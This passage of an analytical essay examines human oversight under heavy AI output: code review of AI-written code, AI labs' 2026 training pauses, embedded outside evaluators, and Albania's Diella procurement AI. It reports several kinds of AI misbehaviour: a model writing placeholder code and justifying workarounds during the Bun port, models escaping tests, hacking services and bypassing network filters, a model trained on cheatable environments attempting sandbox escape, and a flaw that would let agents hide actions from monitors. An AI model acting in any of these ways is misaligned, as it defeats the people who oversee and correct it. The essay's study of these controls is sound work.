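They doubt that a minimum reading time would help. An officer would have to wait longer, but the judge could leave the affidavit open on the screen and do something else. A timer would also make the records less useful, because a 46-second review would no longer stand out.

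Publishing approval rates might embarrass judges who approve everything. Judges who spoke to the researchers were shocked that anyone finished a review within a minute, and the researchers suspect that most judges overestimate their own reading times. But judges could lower their published rate by refusing a few applications at random, and officers could use the figures to choose which judge to ask. The electronic system could prevent officers from choosing by sending each application to a random judge anywhere in the state, since the judge no longer has to be nearby.

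## Code review when AI writes the code

Many software teams require a second person to approve each change to a shared program. The programmer submits the proposed change as a pull request, which colleagues can read and comment on line by line. Once a reviewer approves it, somebody merges it into the program. Unlike a judge with an affidavit, the reviewer can run what she is approving, and she may have to repair it later.

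The second reader mainly catches mistakes. Requiring a second reader also prevents a dishonest employee, or a thief with an employee's password, from changing the program alone. The attackers who published the malicious versions of axios needed only one maintainer's account. After a proper review, at least two people also know how the new code works, which helps if it breaks after its author has left.

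A team could afford all this because code usually took much longer to write than to read.

### A million lines in 11 days

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The figure is the share of merged lines that Anthropic could trace to Claude. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic, which sells Claude for this kind of work, concedes that counting lines overstates the gain in productivity. But reviewers still have to read those lines, and Anthropic calls human code review "a new bottleneck".

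The most extreme published example is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser and has over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Sumner, wanted to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that kept crashing it. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Claude translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days. Sumner supervised about 50 workflows, automated loops that gave tasks to as many as 64 copies of Claude at a time. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a model that the company had not yet released.

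The pull request added just over a million lines. Reading them at an assumed 400 lines an hour would take one reviewer about 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Sumner read a lot of the code, comparing the Zig and Rust versions side by side, but he doesn't describe a second engineer approving the change before he merged it.

Tests and other copies of Claude did most of the checking. Bun's developers had written its tests in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions. On Linux, the tests made almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the port only after every test had passed on every platform and he had confirmed that none had been skipped.

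Whenever one copy of Claude wrote code, at least two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the changed lines, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the new code released a block of memory while another component was still using it, and would then have released it a second time. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer caught the error.

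When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some of the failing functions with placeholders and wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

The port still introduced 19 known regressions, things that had worked before but no longer did. One came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages, but that Rust leaves out of the version users receive. Sumner's team has fixed all 19, and the new version also fixes 128 older bugs. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June. Willison checked this independently by finding the names of 563 Rust files in the installed program.

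A code translation is unusually easy to check because the old program defines what the new one should do. Before anyone can check a new feature, somebody has to decide what correct behaviour is.

### Who reviewed when output doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a "2×" target for engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per person within a year.

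Ten months after the announcement, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2. AI use probably doesn't explain the whole increase. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month, their main estimate of the gain from AI use was 1.46 times. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

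The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because the total tripled, these shares imply that people commented on roughly 1.7 times as many pull requests as before. But the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved twice as many as before without comment. An approval without comment isn't necessarily nominal, since the reviewer may have read carefully and found nothing. But reviewers with twice the work probably read less carefully.

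AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review than others of similar size by the same author. Reviewers made about 9% more comments on them but did not ask for more rounds of revision. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds.

Changes that received a commented review never returned to their earlier speed. The slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, and more than about 73 hours in 2026. The company kept up by letting more changes skip human review, and late in the period it let some through on AI review and automatic approval.

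This fits the conjecture better than the Utah warrants do. Writing became cheap first, and human approval then weakened under the extra volume.

The decline in human review may be concentrated among a few people. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at open-source AI projects from 224 organisations and found that someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Among people who run fleets of AI agents, the rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, and later fell below 30%.

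### What a flat revert rate leaves out

The share of the company's pull requests that engineers merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, as did the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality because, as He and colleagues point out, review had become more lenient or automatic.

The revert rate is more informative. If thinner review had let through many changes that immediately broke the product, engineers would have had to undo more of them. He and colleagues therefore read the revert rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

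But a revert happens only when somebody notices a fault, traces it to a change and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature, which is mild evidence against a large increase in new faults.

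A constant failure rate also means more failures in total as the number of changes grows. If engineers have to undo 1% of changes, they undo 10 a month when there are 1,000 changes and 31 when there are 3,100.

Some harm, like the 25-year-old flaw in curl, would take years to appear in such a figure. A saboteur succeeds when nobody reverts his code. Code that no employee understands may run well until someone has to change it.

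### GitHub's AI reviewer

In February 2025, GitHub introduced Copilot Reviewer, which comments on a pull request but leaves the decision to a human maintainer. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared 689 maintainers who started using it with 1,902 who did not. It measured how each adopter's monthly workload changed relative to that of maintainers who had not yet adopted the tool.

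Adopters reviewed about 10% more pull requests and dealt with 14% more comments on each. Submissions from people rose sharply in the first month, then fell below those in the comparison group, while submissions from bots kept rising. Most of these bots follow fixed rules, such as proposing routine updates, so the result is only weak evidence about AI agents.

Xu and colleagues think that faster, more predictable feedback encourages people to submit more. More submissions may also lead overloaded maintainers to turn to AI for help, as interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest. In the same study, 89% of developers said they checked whether AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid, which also takes time.

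The effect of Copilot reviews on what maintainers accept is harder to establish. At any given moment, maintainers were about 4% more likely to merge a person's pull request that Copilot had reviewed than a pull request it had not reviewed. They were 21.5% less likely to merge a bot's pull request that Copilot had reviewed, relative to the same comparison group. That group includes both people's and bots' work, so the second figure may reflect how maintainers treat bots. Neither figure measures the quality of the merged code.

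### When an AI reviewer is a separate party

Sumner's AI reviewers found real errors, but they were not independent of him. He set their instructions, changed those instructions during the work and merged the code himself, so they could not have stopped him. An AI reviewer can stop an author only if someone else sets its instructions and the author can't merge code it has rejected.

When an engineer directs an AI agent and then approves its code, the approval is not independent. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites research finding that human involvement with AI-written pull requests often consists of steering the agent, with no independent review of the code.

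Control is only part of the matter, because two reviewers under separate control can still overlook the same faults. Suppose one reviewer misses a share q1 of faulty changes and another misses q2. The share that both miss is

q1q2 + ρ√(q1(1−q1)q2(1−q2))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if one reviewer's misses reveal nothing about the other's, and 1 if both miss exactly the same changes. If each misses 10%, the results are:

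| ρ | Both miss | Share of one reviewer's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

At ρ = 0.6, the pair misses more than six times as many faults as two independent reviewers would. A weaker reviewer can be a better second check if their misses are independent of the first reviewer's. If the weaker reviewer misses 30% of faults, the joint miss rate falls to 3%.

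Sabotage is a greater risk than the formula suggests. An attacker with access to the reviewing model can keep rewriting a malicious change until the model passes it, and a second copy of the same model will then probably pass it too.

### How often models err together

Most measurements of shared errors between models come from tasks other than code review. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. If the models' average of 0.77 applied to code review, and two models each missed 10% of faults, 7.9% of faults would get past both. More accurate models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more strongly correlated.

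*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered questions about Colombian law wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4%. That last figure is encouraging for code review, where reviewers don't need to vote. If one reviewer describes a specific bug, a person or a test can often confirm it, although someone also has to check the false alarms.

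The best evidence for code concerns AI and human reviewers. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) gave AI reviewers 1,000 past changes to open-source programs, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. The best AI reviewer described the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging and 64.2% of those that people discovered only afterwards.

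The AI reviewer therefore missed 20.4% of the bugs that human reviewers caught and 35.8% of those they missed. These rates imply a ρ of about 0.1 to 0.17 if the human reviewers missed anywhere from 10% to 90% of all the bugs. This estimate is rough because the two groups of bugs may differ in kind, the models may have seen some of the fixes in training, and the data omit bugs that nobody found. Even so, a person and a model seem to miss bugs much more independently of each other than two models do.

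A model may also favour text that resembles its own. Xu and colleagues cite hiring research in which language models consistently preferred machine-written résumés to human ones, and work on peer review in which superficial rewriting with AI could manipulate AI reviewers' scores, though none of this research tested code. Yang and colleagues guarded against this risk by having models from three companies judge whether each review had found the bug and taking the majority verdict.

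### Keeping the check separate

The easiest precaution is to use another company's model as the reviewer. This should reduce favouritism, and a fault planted in one company's model would not automatically affect the other. But the forecasting correlations were between models from different companies, so switching companies may not remove many shared errors.

Tests that someone else wrote are a more distinct check, because they run the code instead of reading it. AI reviewers seldom run code. The best one in the study by Yang and colleagues did so in only 9.7% of its steps. Bun's tests existed before the port, so a misunderstanding in the translation could not have shaped them. When the same model writes a feature and its tests, it can build one mistake into both. Tests also cover only what their writers thought of. Bun's 19 regressions got past more than a million checks, and code with a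 hidden back door could pass every test in an ordinary suite.

A team can also reserve human approval for high-risk changes. Suppose it receives 3,100 changes a month and its reviewers have time to read 600 properly. If 400 of them affect passwords, payments or the update system, the reviewers can read all of those and a random 200 of the other 2,700. If they reviewed every change instead, each would get less than a fifth of the time it needs.

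A low-risk label could become a way to get changes through review faster. Authors who label their own changes will be tempted to use it generously, so the team might base the label on which files a change touches. A saboteur would then look for a harmless-looking file to change, since the random sample gives such a change a 7% chance of being read by a human. He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes can go without human review and keeping track of the code that people no longer read.

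Limiting how many changes an author may have open at once, as curl now does, automatically slows submissions when reviews slow down. With a limit of two and reviews that take one working day, an author can merge at most two changes a day. In April 2026, the average developer at the company with the 2× target submitted about 2.5 per active day. Changes also need a size limit, or authors will put more into each one. The limit on open changes has to apply to the person responsible, since someone running twenty agents could otherwise have forty open.

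### When the alternative is a tired human

An engineer with forty pull requests waiting may approve the last few without reading them, much as a hurried judge approves a warrant. An AI reviewer doesn't tire and can examine the fortieth as closely as the first. Anthropic has an AI reviewer read every proposed change before it is merged. In a retrospective test, the company estimated that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms its engineers would have had to check.

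Suppose a tired reviewer misses 90% of bugs and an AI reviewer misses 28%, about the rate in the open-source benchmark. If their misses are independent, together they miss 25%. Adding the AI therefore cuts misses from 90% to 25%, but removing the tired human would raise them only to 28%. A rested reviewer with enough time might miss 30%. If the correlation between her misses and the AI's is ρ = 0.15, together they would miss about 11%, less than half as many as the AI alone.

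The AI would perform worse in many companies. Its performance fell by up to 25.5% on private industrial code, where finding a bug more often requires knowing the rest of the project. It was also less effective on large changes that mix several kinds of work.

The benefit of a human reader also depends on her forming her own view. Yang and colleagues describe an experiment in which expert developers received AI-generated reviews. The reviews redirected their attention. The developers found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. A reviewer who reads the code before opening the AI's comments is less likely to miss what the AI missed. Many developers already work differently. In the *Level Up!* survey, 79% used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review.

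AI review also doesn't spread knowledge of the code among staff. If AI wrote a change and AI approved it, the engineer who has to repair it during an outage may be the first person to read it.

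## Training pauses and outside evaluators at AI companies

Developing a new AI model takes a long time partly because people have done most of the work. Researchers think of an improvement, write the code, run experiments, look for bugs and unwanted behaviour, and add what works to a large training run. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a failure at any of these steps can delay the whole process.

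Nobody chose this pace as a safeguard, so it was a latent constraint in Surden's sense. But it gave safety researchers time to study one model before a more capable one arrived, and governments time to respond. If AI takes over the labour, a company that wants that time has to pause to get it. It can also let outsiders check its work.

Suppose a new model takes twelve months to develop, with eight months of researchers' labour, three of computing and one of safety testing. If AI makes the labour four times as fast, the total falls to six months. The company can then develop twice as many models a year, which gives its testers twice as many to examine. The month of testing also becomes more tempting to cut, as with the notice period for the block of flats.

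### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. In September OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

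Until June, OpenAI's agents worked fewer total hours than the people in its research organisation. By mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed attempt presumably adds a full workday to the total.

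People also still direct much of the work. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but the company's computing power had also grown.

In its September system card, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. This is compatible with the index, because if Claude did 26% of the work instantly and AI didn't speed up the rest, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast.

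These measures are hard to verify from outside. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

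### What each pause waited for

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test in July 2026 and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Both companies then paused some of their work.

Most of the pauses concerned reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for its results. The tasks and their scoring rules make up an environment. In every case the company itself decided to pause.

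| Pause in 2026 | Trigger | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic freezes changes to its training environments, April | New environments arrive faster than it can check them | After about a month, with a fresh check of every repaired environment |
| OpenAI halts reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | The Hugging Face attack | After two weeks |
| OpenAI holds back its largest planned training run | The attack, and signs of dangerous hacking ability in a new model, Astra | On 28 August, with new safety requirements in place |
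| Anthropic halts hacking tests of unreleased models | Claude's unauthorised access | With new safeguards in place |
| Anthropic halts its higher-risk training environments | The same incidents | One environment at a time, with some still on hold on 31 August |
| OpenAI halts most work with tools on its most capable models, September | An agent gets past internet restrictions | OpenAI promises to resume only with additional safeguards |

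OpenAI announced the first two of its pauses on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It gave the length of the shorter pause and described the work done during it, but named no test that had to succeed before training resumed. The largest run had to wait for stronger evidence that its models behaved as intended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that this run restarted after the new requirements were in place, while some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

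A pause of fixed length can end too early when nobody knows how long repairs will take. If repairs are equally likely to take one, two, four or eight weeks, a two-week pause ends too early half the time. A pause that lasts until the repairs are complete takes 3.75 weeks on average, and sometimes eight. This is safer, but it gives an impatient company a reason to decide that the repairs are good enough. OpenAI wrote its own requirements and judged whether it had met them.

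During the August pauses, OpenAI isolated untrusted code more strictly, restricted internet access and extended its automated monitoring. If the monitoring system now detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have thirty minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. An unresolved alert should therefore stop the work, whereas a tired judge in Utah's warrant system saves effort by approving. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, so OpenAI could save money by relaxing it.

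Anthropic told Axios that pausing training in some environments gave it time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated systems in which models run (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). In hacking tests, the new monitor blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers also had to agree to new practices, such as checking before each test that the sandbox has no internet access. Some training environments still had to wait for a manual review, and others for a better version of the monitor.

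### A freeze that let reviewers catch up

The April freeze addressed a problem of review capacity. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company was producing training environments faster than ever, and a person had to decide what to do with each one that automated checks flagged. Some environments rewarded cheating, and others set tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Anthropic froze all changes to the environments for about a month, but did not stop training. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments and allowed them back only after they were repaired.

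Like curl's month without reports, the freeze stopped new work from arriving. It also gave the people who had built the environments time to repair them, while other staff rebuilt the review process.

An experiment by Anthropic suggests the checking was worthwhile. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The company suspects its checks prevented worse incidents, but it can't tell how its public models would have turned out without the freeze.

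The freeze did not fix careless approval. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. In a later assessment of the July incidents, Anthropic conceded that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe.

That spring Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

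### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then announced a pause in all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

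OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, so the decision depended on the company's own confidence. It is unclear when the pause ended. In mid-November OpenAI arranged for METR to assess its largest reinforcement learning run, so some of this training had probably resumed by then or was about to.

### Computing power that moves elsewhere

When a company pauses work on one model, it can use the computing power for others. On 7 August OpenAI imposed extra restrictions on Astra. In the following week, the computing power it gave to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while that for other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI says the increase offset about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had used roughly a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

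OpenAI's broader shutdown on 20 July had a larger effect. The company turned off the service that training runs used to execute code, and the total computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. A halt that covers every model therefore slows a company more than one that covers only the most dangerous model.

Whether the substitution is harmful depends on how the computers are used next. Safety tests on an older model could make the next one safer, but experiments that prepare a more capable successor would use up some of the time the pause was meant to gain.

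### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to stop training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Anthropic rolled back this commitment in February 2026.

The company's reason was that its competitors might not pause. It argued similarly in June that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. It wanted a verifiable arrangement for laboratories in several countries to slow down together.

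Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. Such a rule offers the least protection when the race is closest. A company three months ahead of its closest rival could pause for two months and still be a month ahead, but a four-month pause would put it a month behind. If two companies are level and both follow the rule, neither pauses, even if each would gladly pause along with the other.

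Anthropic still paused some of its work that summer after dropping the promise, but the pauses were short. A prior commitment matters most when a pause would be long and expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its commitment before it needed such a pause. A company can rewrite its own safety policy far more easily than IEX could remove its cable, although Anthropic did so publicly.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still opposes a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

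In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi thinks that the United States has a larger lead over China than this argument allows for, and that the worry about rivals would be manageable if it were the only objection. He also sees no explanation of how Amodei would learn that safe development had become impossible. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If Amodei would not, competition can't be his only reason for refusing.

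AI companies, some experts and the Trump administration have promoted outside evaluation as a way to develop AI safely without slowing it, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown but thought research itself was unlikely to slow. He suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. That would protect against misuse by customers, but not against incidents like the Hugging Face hack, which was carried out by models that escaped from a company's internal test.

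A law that applied to every company could remove the disadvantage of pausing alone. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist called in September for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Amodei's proposals for legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. A regulator would need a reliable measure of research speed to enforce such a limit, and so far the companies produce those measures themselves.

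### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei had proposed in an earlier essay, published on 12 September, that each leading company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, so that they could check whether it followed its stated practices. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists this as the first of three steps, followed by coordination among companies in democratic countries and then worldwide coordination. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that Anthropic was adopting the first step immediately. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

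Detailed terms followed in October and November.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Selected by | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Conversations with staff | Much as between colleagues | Freely only with pre-approved employees |
| Company control over publication | Narrow redactions, no veto | Redactions of confidential information, but not of a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
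| Evaluator's answer to redactions | May say publicly that they were unjustified | May explain how they affect the conclusions |
| Announced power to stop training | None | None |

METR's team has Anthropic computers and office space and uses roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

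Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic requires evaluators to own no stake in the company and not to depend on it for money. Evaluators should therefore have less to lose financially from an unfavourable report, but the requirement doesn't settle who pays for the work. Anthropic also still chooses the evaluators, so it could pick agreeable ones, though METR's criticism of the February risk report suggests that it did not do so in this case.

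OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish its findings (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee contacts Apollo without prior approval, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee who wants to report a problem privately would probably keep quiet.

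OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of the access Altman promised.

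### How much six people can examine

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for an authority that can give the bank orders, whereas METR can only publish and depends on public pressure for any effect.

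Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs also thinks the team is too small for the comparison to hold. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag, in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. If a laboratory had 1,000 researchers and used agents as heavily as OpenAI did in August, its people and agents together would do 4,100 workdays of work each day, or almost 700 for each of six evaluators.

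Evaluators can still find important problems without reading everything. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. The two researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system, and a possible way for coding agents to get around security restrictions. Part of their review took place while OpenAI's training was paused.

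OpenAI received a 61-page report from this pilot, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary and couldn't independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. It would have been useful to require a second visit to test the patches before work resumed.

### Auditors under the accord and in Illinois

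On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a signatory can ignore its auditor without breaking the law. OpenAI has said that its agreements with the four assessors support its commitments under the accord. OpenAI chose those assessors itself and negotiated what they may see.

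Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. A company can't drop a legal duty the way Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. But a year is a long time between audits when the share of research that Claude leads can rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. Every 2026 pause known to have ended could have started and finished between two annual audits. An auditor might still find out afterwards whether a company had met its own conditions for restarting, if the company had written them down.

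The blogger thezvi doubts that required reports and audits will have much effect unless lawmakers specify who judges them and what happens after a bad result. He says Anthropic wrote a safety framework to comply with a California law and kept its own separate policy. An auditor who checked only that framework could approve a company that had weakened the policy its staff followed.

In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to ITPro, he claims that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI can't choose the judge or limit the case to a summary it has approved, and a court can order a company to change its practices. But the case could take years, and the incidents it concerns have already happened.

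## Public procurement in Albania and officials who can refuse

Governments buy roads, medicines and computer systems from private companies. The officials who choose the suppliers can refuse to sign, a power that METR's staff at Anthropic lack. These officials can also take bribes to sign, which is how bribery enters public procurement. In September 2025 Albania's government proposed to hand much of this work to an AI system.

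Prime Minister Edi Rama presented the AI system Diella as a minister in his new cabinet. It would oversee all public procurement, according to bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* (2025). DW quotes his promise that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible". Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and the EU expects it to fight corruption first. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) reports that Rama has called Albania "a country of cousins", where everybody knows somebody, and argued that technology has no friends.

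### What Diella has decided

Diella began answering questions on e-Albania, the government's website for public services, in January 2025. By September it had handled 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 documents carried its digital stamp. These figures come from the cabinet's description of Diella, reproduced in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. According to the description, Diella's mission is to improve access to services, digitise state documents and bring AI into important sectors, with no mention of choosing suppliers.

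Diella was never legally a minister. Two presidential decrees of September 2025 made Rama responsible for setting it up and running it, but neither appointed it to the cabinet. Opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if the system made a mistake or helped someone commit fraud.

Thirty-nine of them asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of the decrees. In October 2026 a majority of the court rejected the request. In its reasons, published on 9 November, the court described Diella as a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). The court held that it could not review the decrees as general rules, because they concerned only Rama, and that the lawmakers had no standing to bring a dispute over powers. It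 therefore did not rule on the substance of their complaint.

The court still set out principles for public bodies that use AI. A technological tool can't create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, and the official who legally holds a power remains responsible for how it is used. Two judges dissented. They thought the court should have decided the case and that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility, as 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) reports.

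By November 2026 the government's account of the project was much more modest than the announcement.

| Announced in September 2025 | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| An AI minister | A platform for which the Prime Minister answers |
| AI oversees all public procurement | The government says it is ready to start building the new procurement system |
| Tenders that nobody can corrupt | People will make the decisions, with AI supporting each stage |

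The right-hand column relies mainly on *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, from the government's own Media and Information Agency. Nothing in its account suggests that Diella has chosen a supplier, and Rama had said earlier that he was not delegating final decisions to Diella. Official timetables have varied. The economy minister gave a target of autumn the following year in the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, while Abc News, in an October 2026 headline, *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*, reported that AI would start work in procurement that autumn.

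Rama also cited figures on the existing procurement system. Contracts negotiated without competition made up 31% of procedures in 2012 and 2.4% last year. In 2025, 23% of Albanian contracts attracted only one bid, compared with 32.3% in the EU. These results can't be attributed to Diella. They are also weak evidence of honest tendering, because a rigged tender can have two bidders.

Since the announcement, the most visible action against procurement fraud has come from SPAK, a special anti-corruption prosecutor's office founded in 2019. About two months after Diella's appointment, SPAK asked for Deputy Prime Minister Belinda Balluku to be suspended, accusing her of violating equality in public tenders. Rama tried to have her suspension overturned. The Constitutional Court split four to four and so dismissed his request, according to Vox News' *The Constitutional Court indicates when it will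 announce the decision* (2026).

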